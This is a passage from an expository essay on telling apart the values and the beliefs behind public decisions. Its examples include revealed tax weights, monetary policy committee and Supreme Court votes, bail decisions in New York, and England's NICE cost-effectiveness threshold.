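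Bourguignon and Spadaro found by trial and error that negative weights appeared once the elasticity passed about 0.35 with the contributions, or 0.75 without them. The result also depends on how top incomes are distributed. At an elasticity of 0.5, and using Piketty's estimate of how French top incomes thin out, tax rates could reach 58.8% without negative weights, slightly above the highest rate in their sample, 57%. Their own survey and a larger one suggested a thinner tail, which lowers the limit to below 55%. When they allowed for people working more because tax has made them poorer, the average weight on everyone above a given point turned negative only beyond the 95th percentile, instead of around the 92nd.

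Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three readings. French officials may have underestimated how much people respond to taxes. They may really have given the rich a negative weight. Or the schedule may have come out of political bargaining, with nobody maximising anything, and left room for a reform from which everyone could gain. Bourguignon and Spadaro thought the second and third more likely than the first. They seem less settled on whether the high elasticity is plausible. In 2005 they described an elasticity high enough to produce negative weights as unreasonable, but in the abstract of the journal version, *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (2012), they say that negative weights may appear under a plausible scenario.

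The case that these tax rates reflect hostility to the rich is weak, because it depends on single workers responding to taxes about as strongly as married women. A belief that the elasticity is low would explain the same rates without hostility, and several French estimates supported that belief.

### What people do when taxes rise

An analyst must also assume how people respond to taxes and benefits. People who take a low-paid job often lose benefits as well as paying tax. Suppose the two together take 80% of their earnings. Diamond and Saez show that in a model where people adjust their earnings in small steps, an 80% rate is optimal if the elasticity is 0.5 and the weight on people without work is 3. If people choose only whether to work, and the elasticity of that choice is also 0.5, 80% is optimal under their formula for that case only if the weight on low-paid workers is −1. The same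 rate could therefore reflect generosity to people without work or hostility to low-paid workers.

Kärkkäinen's *Revealed preferences for redistribution and government's elasticity expectations* shows this with real data on childless adults in Finland. Assuming that taxes and benefits did not affect whether people worked, the weights for 2006 looked close to those of a conventional objective, though the lowest-paid workers still got less weight than other groups. Assuming a participation elasticity of 0.5, the lowest-paid workers had a negative weight.

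Ordinary beliefs could require odd values, and the reverse was also true when Kärkkäinen ran the method the other way, fixing the values and solving for the beliefs. For Finland in 1995, he assumed weights that fell in proportion to disposable income. If people adjusted only how much they earned, the government would have had to expect elasticities between 0.26 and 0.98, while earlier research put them between 0.02 and 0.05 for most groups. If people chose only whether to work, the government would have had to expect an elasticity of −0.05 among the lowest-paid, meaning that fewer of them would work if work paid better.

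Couples raise a further difficulty, because one partner's decision to work can depend on the other's pay. Isaak and Jessen (2026), in *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy*, simulated small tax cuts in Germany with a model in which couples decide together. If a tax cut gives a group €1 but costs the budget €1.25 after people respond, a government that considers the cut just worthwhile must value €1 for that group as much as €1.25 in the budget. By this measure, the German system implies that a euro for the poorest tenth of households is worth about three times as much as a euro for a household in the middle.

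At low and middle incomes, Isaak and Jessen found much higher weights for couples than for singles. Tax cuts at those incomes are expensive because some better-off couples respond by working less, often through the second earner. A standard model that restricts such responses gives noticeably different weights, especially for couples relative to singles. An analyst using that model might miss an apparent preference for couples, or report one that depends on how the model treats second earners.

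The optimal top tax rate depends on why the rich respond to tax, as well as how much. *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for high earners* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2015) summarises work by Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva that separates three responses: working less, avoiding tax, and bargaining less hard for higher pay. When an executive bargains less hard, the money stays available for other people, so the economy loses nothing overall. With this distinction, the optimal top rate is 83%, compared with 57% when a single elasticity covers all three responses, which is the top-rate formula's result for *e* = 0.5 and *g* = 0. A government that accepted the bargaining explanation and still chose 42.5% would have to value top earners more than the table suggests.

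Governments may also think that inequality itself does harm. In thesis work with Frank Cowell, Stostad (2023) treats the social effects of inequality as harmful to everyone and finds that optimal top rates may then exceed 90%. An analyst who thought that American officials believed this would have to infer an even higher weight on the rich to explain why the top rate was only 42.5%.

### The same values with different beliefs about effort and luck

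*g* can also reflect beliefs. Suppose two countries agree that a dollar earned through effort should get a weight of 0.9 and a dollar gained through luck should get none. One thinks luck accounts for 20% of top incomes, so its average weight on top earners is 0.72. The other thinks luck accounts for half, so its average weight is 0.45. If both expect an elasticity of 0.25 and have the same income distribution, the first will choose a top rate of about 43% and the second about 59%. An analyst who knew the elasticity exactly would still report that the second country cares less about its rich, although both follow the same principle.

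Several economists have modelled how such differences might last. In Piketty's *Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics* (1995), people share the same idea of a good society but don't know how far income depends on effort. Families learn from their own experience. They could learn more by trying different levels of effort, but this requires sacrifice, so many stop before they find the truth. Those who conclude that effort matters little work less hard and vote for more redistribution. Countries with the same values can settle on different tax rates because their people drew different conclusions from their histories.

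In *Fairness and Redistribution* (2005), Alesina and Angeletos assume that people accept inequality that comes from effort or talent but want to correct inequality that comes from luck or connections. If people expect high taxes, they work and invest less. Luck then accounts for a larger share of the differences in income, so high taxes seem fair. If people expect low taxes, effort accounts for a larger share, so low taxes seem fair. Two societies with the same values can therefore hold different beliefs about luck and choose different taxes. Measuring the role of luck in each society would confirm its beliefs but wouldn't show that the two share the same values.

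In Bénabou and Tirole's *Belief in a Just World and Redistributive Politics* (2006), people have a motive to believe that effort pays, because the belief helps them persevere and encourage their children. The motive is stronger when taxes are low, since people's living standards then depend more on their own earnings. Low taxes therefore encourage the belief, and people who hold it vote for low taxes. With a generous welfare state, people need the belief less, and more of them continue to support redistribution.

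These models are theoretical, so they show that shared values can lead to different taxes, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need evidence about beliefs that doesn't come from the tax schedules.

### Equal sacrifice

So far, the government has been choosing taxes to get the best total outcome. Under an older principle, taxes should reduce everyone's well-being by the same amount. Young (1990), in *Progressive Taxation and Equal Sacrifice*, showed that this principle can also account for actual tax schedules.

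Suppose that an extra pound is worth less to people with higher incomes, and let η measure how quickly its value falls. At income *y*, an extra pound is worth y^(−η). Someone with income *y* pays tax *T*, and their sacrifice is the well-being they would have had without the tax minus the well-being they have with it. If they earn one more pound, their well-being without tax would rise by y^(−η). With tax, they keep 1 − m of the pound, where *m* is the marginal rate, so their well-being rises by (1 − m) × (y − T)^(−η). Their sacrifice stays the same only if these two gains are equal. Rearranging gives:

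η = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate)

With a marginal rate of 40% and an average rate of 25%, this is ln(0.60)/ln(0.75), or about 1.78. An extra pound would then be worth less than a third as much to someone with twice the income.

The elasticity of taxable income doesn't appear in this formula. A government that wants equal sacrifices needs to know how a tax rise would change people's work only to predict how much money the tax will raise. The principle can also imply a very different view of the rich. If 40% were a top rate, the top-rate formula would give top earners a weight of 0.75, with *a* at 1.5 and *e* at 0.25. Under equal sacrifice, with η at 1.78, a pound is worth only a sixtieth as much to someone with ten times the income. A government could believe that and still not tax the rich more heavily, because it wants everyone to give up the same amount of well-being.

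Besides equal sacrifice, one alternative is an objective that penalizes both inequality and large tax bills. Jessen, Metzing and Rostam-Afschar (2022), in *Optimal Taxation When the Tax Burden Matters*, found that the German tax system is consistent with this objective but conflicts with one that counts only people's well-being and penalizes inequality. They could explain the systems of several other European countries and the United States in the same way.

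Some principles of this kind can't be turned into a social objective. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) examines weights that rise with the amount of tax a person pays. In its example, a person can be equally well off under two taxes. One would take all their earnings, so they don't work and pay nothing. The other is a fixed charge, which they work to pay. They get more weight under the fixed charge because they pay more tax. The paper shows that no consistent ranking of tax policies fits these weights.

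### How governments use these estimates

Governments have used η estimated from tax schedules mainly to set the social discount rate. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will be worth less to them than it is to people today. Appraisers therefore often add η times the expected growth rate to a basic allowance for preferring benefits sooner. The European Commission's *Guide to Cost-Benefit Analysis of Investment Projects* (2014) gives the equal-sacrifice formula as a way to estimate η for this purpose. The 2003 edition of the British Treasury's *Green Book* took η to be about 1 and cited, among other evidence, Cowell and Gardiner's *Welfare Weights* (1999), which drew partly on British income tax.

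With a basic allowance of 1.5% and growth of 2% a year, an η of 1 gives a discount rate of 3.5%, so a benefit worth £1 million in fifty years is worth about £179,000 today. An η of 1.78 raises the rate to about 5.1% and reduces the benefit's value today to about £85,000. η can also serve as the exponent in distributional weights. For a group on half the median income, replacing the *Green Book*'s current 1.3 with 1.78 would raise the weight from about 2.5 to 3.4. If the legislators who wrote the tax schedule had no interest in equal sacrifice, an appraiser would have little reason to use 1.78 for either purpose.

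Weights from the inverse-optimum method have so far appeared mostly in academic work. Lockwood and Weinzierl used theirs to estimate how much economic growth Americans would have given up between 1979 and 2010 for the rest to be shared in proportion to existing incomes. With the 2010 weights and an elasticity of 0.3, the estimate was 4.3% of average growth. Doubling the assumed elasticity roughly doubled such estimates, and using the 1980 weights instead of the 2010 weights tripled the 4.3% figure.

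## Evidence that separates beliefs from values

A government may tax the rich lightly because it values their income, or because it expects them to respond strongly to higher rates. A similar ambiguity arises whenever a decision's results are uncertain.

Suppose a ministry can put up a temporary barrier this year to protect a town from its river. In the standard model, the ministry compares the barrier's cost with the probability of a flood multiplied by how bad it thinks a flood would be. If it puts the probability at 10% and counts a flood as equivalent to losing £100 million, it will pay up to £10 million for the barrier. If it puts the probability at 5% and counts a flood as equivalent to losing £200 million, it will also pay up to £10 million. We can therefore infer only the product of the two numbers from what the ministry is willing to pay.

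### Why bets don't settle it

Economists classically infer beliefs from choices by offering the same prize on different events. If the ministry would rather win £1 million if there is a flood than if a red ball is drawn from an urn with 20 red balls in 100, it seems to think that a flood is more than 20% likely. Leonard Savage built a general theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showing that anyone whose choices among bets meet certain conditions acts as if they had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility.

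The inference requires the prize to be worth the same whether or not the town floods. But a ministry with families to rehouse may value an extra pound more in a flood, in which case economists call its utility state-dependent. Here are two ministries that would make identical bets:

| | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of a flood | 10% | 25% |
| Worth of a pound, flood : dry | 3 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
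| Probability × worth, flood : dry | 0.30 : 0.90 | 0.25 : 0.75 |

In both cases the products are in the ratio of one to three. Ministry A values a flood bet at 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 per pound of prize. The urn pays out in wet and dry years alike, so a pound from it is worth 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.2 on average, and a 25% chance of that pound is also worth 0.30. Ministry A is therefore indifferent between the flood bet and an urn with 25 red balls, and so is Ministry B. An analyst who assumes that a pound is always worth the same will conclude that both ministries put the probability of a flood at 25%.

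In general, the ministry chooses the option *x* that maximises Σ p(s) · u_s(x), where p(s) is the probability of state *s* and u_s is the utility function for that state. An analyst can replace p(s) with any other positive probabilities q(s) and multiply each u_s by p(s)/q(s). Every product stays the same, so the ministry's choices do too.

The economist Edi Karni has argued that Savage's probabilities are unique only by the convention that a prize has the same utility in every state, and that choices among bets can't confirm this convention. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed asking people how they would choose if the states had hypothetical probabilities. If Ministry A would trade three pounds in a dry year for one in a flood when told to treat the two as equally likely, a pound must be worth three times as much to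 it in a flood. Its real bets then imply a flood probability of 10%. But this method requires the ministry to answer a hypothetical question, and a record of its past decisions doesn't contain the answer.

### Asking people what they expect

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should ask people for their expectations, as probabilities. Economists have usually inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people hold particular expectations, and the answers would let them check or relax those assumptions. If the ministry's officials had put the chance of a flood at 10% before they placed any bets, the analyst could rule out Ministry B.

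The question asks for probabilities because a single forecast may differ from the average expected loss. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* describes research by Berkeley Dietvorst, which found that people often prefer a prediction with a better chance of being exactly right, even if it risks a larger error. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no flood damage and a 40% chance of £100 million in damage. The forecast most likely to be exactly right is zero, but the average expected loss is £40 million. An analyst who took zero as the ministry's expected loss would not understand why it spent anything on a barrier.

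With an institution, the analyst also has to decide whose expectations to measure. The engineers may say 10% while the minister who signs the order privately thinks 25%. For most past decisions, including the American tax changes that Lockwood and Weinzierl studied, nobody seems to have asked the people involved what they expected. Researchers without such data have looked for settings where beliefs and values should affect decisions differently.

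### Interest rates at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee votes on the interest rate, and the Bank publishes each member's vote. A member who votes for a higher rate may especially dislike inflation or may expect more of it. Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, tried to tell these two explanations apart using 142 meetings between 1997 and 2009. At 64% of those meetings, at least one member disagreed with the majority.

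In their model, the economy needs either the higher or the lower of two rates, and nobody knows which. All members see the same public evidence, and each also makes a private assessment. A number θ, between 0 and 1, describes how bad a member thinks it is to set the rate too low compared with setting it too high. At 0.5, the member considers the two errors equally bad. A member with a θ of 0.65 votes for the higher rate if they think it is at least 35% likely to be right, while a member with a θ of 0.34 votes for it only if they think it is at least 66% likely to be right.

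Hansen and colleagues assumed that all members start from the same probability that the higher rate is right, based on the public evidence. They estimated this probability mainly from a Reuters survey of 30 to 50 market economists before each meeting. Under this assumption, a member who dislikes inflation more will vote for the higher rate more often, whether or not the economy needs it. A better-informed member will vote for it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. No data set records which rate the economy needed at each meeting, so the researchers inferred this from the survey and from how members' votes moved together.

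Five of the nine members are internal, meaning they are executives of the Bank, and the Chancellor appoints the other four from outside. Hansen and colleagues found that internal members made more accurate private assessments. If members simply vote for the rate they think best, the average θ is 0.65 for internal members and 0.34 for external ones, a large difference in values. If members instead reason that their vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and consider what such a split would imply about the economy, the averages are 0.54 and 0.51. The simpler account of voting better predicted votes in meetings left out of the estimation, but only by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, which is weak evidence that the two groups want different things.

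The estimates of θ also depend on the shared starting probability. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish different starting beliefs from different values. Suppose both groups think the two errors are equally bad, but when the public evidence is evenly balanced, internal members start at 65% and external members at 34%. They would then vote exactly as if they all started at 50% and had θs of 0.65 and 0.34 respectively. Members who had worked in central banks before joining the committee seemed particularly averse to inflation. They may care more about it, or they may have spent years using economic models that tend to predict it.

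The finding that private assessments matter is firmer, because the estimates of members' accuracy are the same under both accounts of voting and should hold under different starting beliefs. When the public evidence was evenly balanced, an internal member would choose the right rate about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for one with no private assessment. Two members with the same values would therefore often vote differently.

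Some votes may reflect members' concern for their reputations rather than their values or beliefs about the economy. In *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, Hansen and McMahon (2010) found signs that external members exaggerate their expertise to win reappointment, which they can do by voting against the market's view. In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2015) found that members became less tough on inflation over time, as expected if newcomers were trying to build a reputation for toughness. An analyst who studied only members' early votes would overestimate how much they disliked inflation.

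### Votes on the US Supreme Court

Hansen and colleagues adapted their method from Iaryczower and Shum (2012), in *The Value of Information in the Court*. Iaryczower and Shum studied cases from 1953 to 2008 in which all nine justices of the US Supreme Court voted. They assume that the law favours either the plaintiff or the defendant in each case, and that each justice forms an imperfect view of which. A justice rules for the plaintiff if:

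evidence ratio ≥ π/(1 − π) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

Here ρ is the probability, before the justice studies the case, that the law favours the plaintiff. The justice's bias, π, is how probable this must be for them to rule for the plaintiff. The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the justice's reading of the case would be if the law favoured the plaintiff than if it favoured the defendant.

Belief and bias are multiplied together, as in the flood example. A justice who starts at 60% and needs to reach 60% has a right-hand side of 1.5 × 0.67, or 1. A justice who starts at 50% and needs to reach 50% also has a right-hand side of 1, so the two would vote the same way whenever they read the case the same way.

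Iaryczower and Shum separate beliefs from values by assuming that all nine justices share the same ρ. Justices with good information and little bias will tend to vote together, sometimes for the plaintiff and sometimes for the defendant. How often the majority favours plaintiffs then indicates ρ. A justice who almost always votes for the same side has a strong bias, and one who votes for both sides but often disagrees with the other justices has poor information. This method cannot be used for a judge who sits alone. When Iaryczower and Shum let ρ differ between justices, the estimates behaved poorly.

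They found that justices' views of the particular case overturned their initial leanings about 44% of the time. The figure was 38% for cases about basic rights, where one would expect ideology to matter more. If the model correctly identifies what counts as information, justices were not simply voting their ideology.

It may not have, because the model treats agreement between justices as a sign that they have seen what the law requires. An unusually sympathetic plaintiff might sway all nine through values they share, and the model would count their agreement as information. Iaryczower and Shum control for the type of case and whether each party is a government, but nobody records how sympathetic a plaintiff is. The Court also chooses which cases to hear, so they are not a random sample. Iaryczower and Shum note that ρ absorbs this selection, so it is not a pure measure of what the justices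 believed.

Estimates of the justices' bias depend on the assumed account of voting even more than those for the Bank do. For one kind of basic-rights case between 1994 and 2004, π was between 0.45 and 0.52 for all nine justices, close to neutral, if each voted only on their own view of the case. If they also considered when their vote would be decisive, π was between 0.16 and 0.18, a strong leaning towards plaintiffs. Iaryczower and Shum have some evidence for the second account, because justices' votes in basic-rights and criminal cases varied with the ideology and qualifications of their colleagues.

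Better prediction won't separate beliefs from values. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court data that correctly predicted 74% of individual votes and 82% of case outcomes in the term that began in 2024. He describes the model as learning the justices' preferences and legal commitments. But a justice with stable beliefs about how the world works is just as predictable as one with stable values, so the model can forecast the votes of both without distinguishing between them.

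### Releasing defendants in New York

Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, and they are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Each judge decides alone, so an analyst can't compare votes on the same case but can see whether released defendants appeared. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022; journal version 2024) used these outcomes to test whether any values could reconcile a judge's decisions with accurate beliefs.

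The test needs two assumptions. The first is an exclusion restriction, which means that some factor affects the decision through only one channel. For example, judges may be harsher on defendants of a certain race or age because of their values, but everything else on file, such as missed court dates, affects only their estimate of risk. The second assumption is that chance largely determines which judge hears a case, because judges work rotating shifts. This helps with a gap in the data, since nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have turned up for court.

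To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants with a low predicted risk, all of the same race and age.

- The lenient judge releases 95, and 5 of them miss court. Even if all 5 detained defendants would have missed it too, no more than 10 of the 100 would have done so.
- The strict judge releases 80, and 4 of them miss court. Her 100 defendants are similar, so at most 6 of the 20 she detains would have missed court, or 30%.
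- The strict judge also releases 50 defendants with a high predicted risk, and 20 of them miss court, or 40%.

If she releases everyone whose risk is below some limit, that limit must be at least 40%, because the high-risk defendants she released had an average risk of 40%. But it must also be at most 30%, because the low-risk defendants she detained had an average risk of no more than 30%. No limit satisfies both conditions. Whatever she noticed in court that isn't on file can't explain the contradiction, because the averages already reflect it. She could have had fewer missed appearances with the same number of people in jail by detaining some of the high-risk defendants she released in place of low-risk defendants she detained.

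Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who heard about 243,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. When he allowed values to depend on race and age, 48% of the judges failed. After correcting for failures expected by chance across so many tests, he put the share at 20% or more. When he allowed values to depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony, the share was 56% before the correction and 32% after. The judges who failed behaved as if the riskiest and safest defendants differed less in risk than they did.

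If these are mistakes of belief, officials could correct them without changing anyone's values. Rambachan estimates that using an algorithm only for the very high-risk and very low-risk defendants whose risk these judges misjudged would not worsen results, and could improve them by up to 20% on a measure that counts both missed appearances and detentions. Replacing the judges completely with the algorithm could make results up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to unnecessary detention.

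Whether they are mistakes depends on the exclusion restriction. Suppose a judge thinks jail is especially cruel to homeless people, who may also miss court more often. She would release some high-risk defendants for that reason and could fail the test even if her beliefs were accurate. Rambachan shows that if every recorded characteristic can affect a judge's values, and the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as those released, the decisions are always consistent with accurate beliefs.

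Passing the test doesn't show that a judge's beliefs are accurate, either. The test can detect a judge who misjudges defendants' relative risk, but a judge who overestimates everyone's risk in the same proportion will still rank defendants correctly and look like an accurate but stricter judge. Judges may also react to things unrelated to risk. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of judicial decision-making, describes courtrooms as noisy places where judges pick up irrelevant cues along with useful information.

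Studies of racial bias in bail often don't separate values from mistaken beliefs. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) use "racial bias" to cover both preferences and inaccurate stereotypes. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) similarly define a judge as biased if accurate predictions alone can't explain the decisions. Such a judge might hold Black defendants to a stricter standard or might overestimate the risk of releasing them. In later work on New York, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to how judges decide rather than to differences in the defendants' risk. That is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but an official who wants to end it would still need to know whether to give judges better information or confront their prejudice.

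### What officials write down

Institutions also leave written evidence of their beliefs in forecasts, impact assessments and the reasons judges give. If the ministry's assessment gives a 10% chance of a flood, the analyst can use that figure to work out how bad the ministry thinks a flood would be. But officials may choose the figure to justify a decision they have already made.

Evidence from transport projects partly supports this objection. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 projects and found that planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine in ten. If these errors were honest, planners should also have overestimated costs often, and the errors should have shrunk with experience. Neither happened, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters had misrepresented costs to get projects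 approved. An analyst who assumed such forecasts were sincere would think that governments believed these projects were cheap, and would underestimate how much they wanted them.

Judges' stated reasons have a similar weakness, since judges write opinions to persuade other judges, lawyers and the public. Larsen, a legal scholar, told the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court that justices increasingly cite briefs from outside groups, at a time when facts are easy to manipulate. A justice who quotes a statistic from such a brief may have relied on it to decide or found it afterwards. Some records don't attribute reasons to individuals. In the period Hansen and colleagues studied, the Bank of England published its members' votes by name, but not who said what in the meeting.

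Written beliefs deserve more trust if officials recorded them before the decision, or if the same figure also had consequences they wanted to avoid. Suppose the ministry uses 10% both to request money for the barrier and to decide whether to allow new houses by the river. A higher figure would have helped it get the money and a lower one would have helped it approve the houses, so 10% is probably what it believes. If it uses 25% for the barrier and 5% for the houses, it is choosing each figure to support the decision it wants. Independent forecasters have less reason to do this, but decision-makers may not believe their forecasts. When Congress cut the top tax rate in 1986, for example, some members may have expected a much stronger response than the Congressional Budget Office did.

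### Changing beliefs on purpose

Researchers can try to change people's beliefs, instead of measuring them, and see whether their policy preferences change too. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso surveyed people in France, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States about how easily children from poor families can get ahead. Americans were more optimistic than Europeans. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group pessimistic information about social mobility and asked everyone which policies they supported.

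Participants were randomly chosen to see the information, so the two groups should have had the same values on average beforehand. Any later difference in the policies they supported must come from the information. On average, those who saw it supported more redistribution, especially policies meant to give children more equal opportunities. So at least part of the disagreement over redistribution comes from beliefs about mobility.

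The effect came from left-wing respondents. Right-wing respondents did not support more redistribution after seeing the same information. They may care less about unequal opportunities, or, as Alesina and colleagues suggest, they may see government as the problem. Someone who thinks that government programmes fail has no reason to want more of them, however worried they are about poor children. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to change or measure beliefs about government. Even then, the results would describe survey respondents and not the legislators who vote on the policies.

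## Budgets, technology and missing policy tools

Two ministries can agree on every fact and share every value and still decide differently, because one of them has more money.

### Four health projects

Suppose a health ministry can choose among four projects that cost £10 million each. It wants to save as many years of life as it can, regardless of whose they are.

| Project | Cost per life-year | Life-years saved | With £20 million | With £30 million |
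|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £5,000 | 2,000 | fund | fund |
| B | £10,000 | 1,000 | fund | fund |
| C | £20,000 | 500 | refuse | fund |
| D | £40,000 | 250 | refuse | refuse |

With a budget of £20 million, the last project the ministry funds costs £10,000 per life-year, and with £30 million the last project costs £20,000. An analyst who took this cost as the value of a life-year would report that the value had doubled, although the ministry's objective had not changed.

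The shadow price of a budget is how much the objective improves when the budget grows by one unit. A ministry with £20 million could fund C with another £10 million, so extra money saves one life-year per £20,000. A ministry with £30 million could fund D with another £10 million, so extra money saves only one life-year per £40,000. Neither figure depends on how much the ministry thinks a life-year is worth in money.

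That value matters once the ministry can return money to taxpayers. Let *v* be the most it would take from taxpayers to save a life-year, and *c* the cost per life-year of the last project it funds. Let μ be the budget's shadow price in pounds, meaning the net gain from permission to spend one more pound. Economists also call μ the constraint's multiplier. If the ministry can adjust its spending smoothly, its best choice satisfies this first-order condition:

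v / c = 1 + μ

The left side is the value of what the last pound buys. The right side is the pound plus a premium for how tight the budget is. If spending stops at £20,000 per life-year, the ministry may value a life-year at £20,000 and have all the money it wants (μ = 0). Or it may value a life-year at £60,000 and be short of money (μ = 2), or at £200,000 and be very short (μ = 9). An analyst can learn from the stopping point alone only that *v* is at least £20,000.

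We could infer more if the ministry left money unspent. If it had £40 million, funded A, B and C, and gave back the rest, it must value a life-year at between £20,000 and £40,000. But a ministry may fund D anyway if it expects the treasury to cut next year's budget by whatever amount it gives back.

### England's threshold for new medicines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund, and the NHS must normally pay for those it recommends. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health or an equivalent mix of longer and better life. NICE (2025) explains that a medicine typically counted as cost-effective if its extra cost over current care was no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained.

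According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE began in 1999 without an explicit threshold and adopted that range in 2004. The range followed the pattern of its committees' past decisions and was meant as a compromise between affordability and access. An analyst who uses NICE's later decisions to infer the value England puts on a year of healthy life may therefore be recovering the habits of its early committees instead.

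The threshold could also reflect a budget. The University of York's *Introducing 'more patient reality' into NHS spending decisions* describes it as the extra NHS cost that would displace a given amount of health elsewhere. On that account, it should match the NHS's shadow price, which Claxton and colleagues estimated in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost-effectiveness threshold* (2015). They compared spending and deaths from particular diseases across local health bodies, worked out how a change in total spending would affect 23 areas of care, and converted the results into QALYs. Their central estimate, based on 2008 spending, was that the NHS lost one QALY for every £12,936 of additional costs. At that rate, a medicine costing £30,000 per QALY takes about 2.3 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides.

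The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2015) objected that a shortage of data had forced Claxton and colleagues to rely on many strong assumptions, but it accepted the premise that the threshold should equal what the NHS gives up. The OHE receives money from the drug industry's trade association, according to Claxton and colleagues' declaration of interests. Its objection is still reasonable, because a figure based on deaths needs further assumptions before it can cover pain or disability.

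If the estimate is roughly right, NICE's range was too high for an institution that only wanted the most health from a fixed budget. NICE may have given extra weight to patients waiting for new medicines, or wanted to reward drug research. It may also have underestimated how much other NHS spending achieved, since the estimate first appeared nine years after NICE adopted the range. But that can't explain why NICE kept the range afterwards, unless it found the estimate unconvincing.

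### The change of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, the UK government's *Landmark UK-US pharmaceuticals deal to safeguard medicines access and drive vital investment* announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal. In return, British medicines would enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years. The full text, USTR's *Arrangement between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), lists the new range among the British commitments, along with a promise to double spending on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of GDP by 2036. According to Pulse Today, the agreement followed President Trump's threats of higher tariffs, and drug companies had cancelled or paused nearly £2 billion of investment in Britain that year.

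A larger budget is another possible explanation for the rise. The health department told The Pharmaceutical Journal, in *NICE medicines thresholds*, that a larger medicines budget would make the higher threshold possible. In the four-project example, more money raises the stopping point without any change in values. But the money has to be new to the NHS. Under the USTR text, medicines rise from 10% to 12% of the NHS budget by 2036, so the share for everything else falls from 90% to 88%. Unless the total budget grows enough to compensate, other services will have to give up more valuable care, and a threshold based on displaced health should fall.

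Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, argues that the deal's expected cost of about £3 billion could produce 618,000 QALYs if the NHS spent it on prevention, which is about £4,900 per QALY. If the figure is correct, the government has agreed to pay up to £35,000 per QALY for new drugs when it could get the same benefit from prevention for about £4,900. That makes little sense for an institution that maximises health within one budget.

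The 2004 range seems to reflect both committee judgement and concern about affordability. The negotiation best explains the rise, because the new figures are a term of the agreement and the government's stated reasons were largely about the drug industry. The rise may still reflect a value, since ministers presumably thought that exports and investment were worth the loss to NHS patients. To quantify that judgement, an analyst would need to know what ministers expected the tariffs to do. The health economists Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) warn in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the change could stop cost-effectiveness analysis from informing decisions.

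The change would barely show in NICE's approvals. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the new range to add three to five. It doesn't routinely reopen old refusals, so the list of medicines the NHS funds will reflect decisions made under two thresholds. The Department of Health and Social Care's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (July 2026) set out how NICE's work should support growth, so an analyst can't assume that NICE's aims stayed fixed either.

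For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000, citing the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for so few patients. This explains why the medicines are expensive, but not why the NHS should buy them. A ministry that counted everyone's life-years equally refused project D because it was expensive. NICE's policy therefore needs some further aim, such as giving people with rare diseases a fair chance of treatment. That aim may be weaker than valuing these patients' health up to ten times as much as other people's, as the range might suggest.

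### When the right tool is missing

Suppose a government wants to help poor households but can't send them cash, because it has no list of who is poor and many people have no bank account. It can still subsidise goods in shops. A poor household spends £200 a year on bread and a rich one spends £300, and there are equal numbers of each. If they don't buy more bread in response, a 20% subsidy gives the poor household £40 a year and the rich one £60.

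The government values a pound at 3 in a poor household, 0.5 in a rich one and 1 in the treasury. Each £100 spent on the bread subsidy gives £40 to poor households and £60 to rich ones. The government values this at 40 × 3 + 60 × 0.5 = 150, more than the 100 it would be worth in the treasury, so it adopts the subsidy. The same £100 sent to a poor household would be worth 300. A petrol subsidy that gave £10 to the poor and £90 to the rich would be worth only 75. The government picks bread because the poor receive a larger share of a bread subsidy than of a subsidy on any other good it could choose.

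An analyst who assumes that the government could have used cash transfers will wonder why it gave £60 to the rich, and may conclude that it wants people to eat bread. With a 20% subsidy, shoppers keep buying until the last pound's worth of bread is worth only 80p to them, so the analyst would infer that the government places an extra 20p of value on it. This is plausible, since some governments do care about nutrition, but here the inference comes entirely from a wrong assumption about the feasible set.

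The law can also remove a tool. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* explains that ministers had no power to tell NICE which threshold to use. NICE's standard threshold range stayed at the same cash figures for over two decades while prices rose, so it fell in real terms. That fall doesn't necessarily show that successive ministers valued patients' health less and less.

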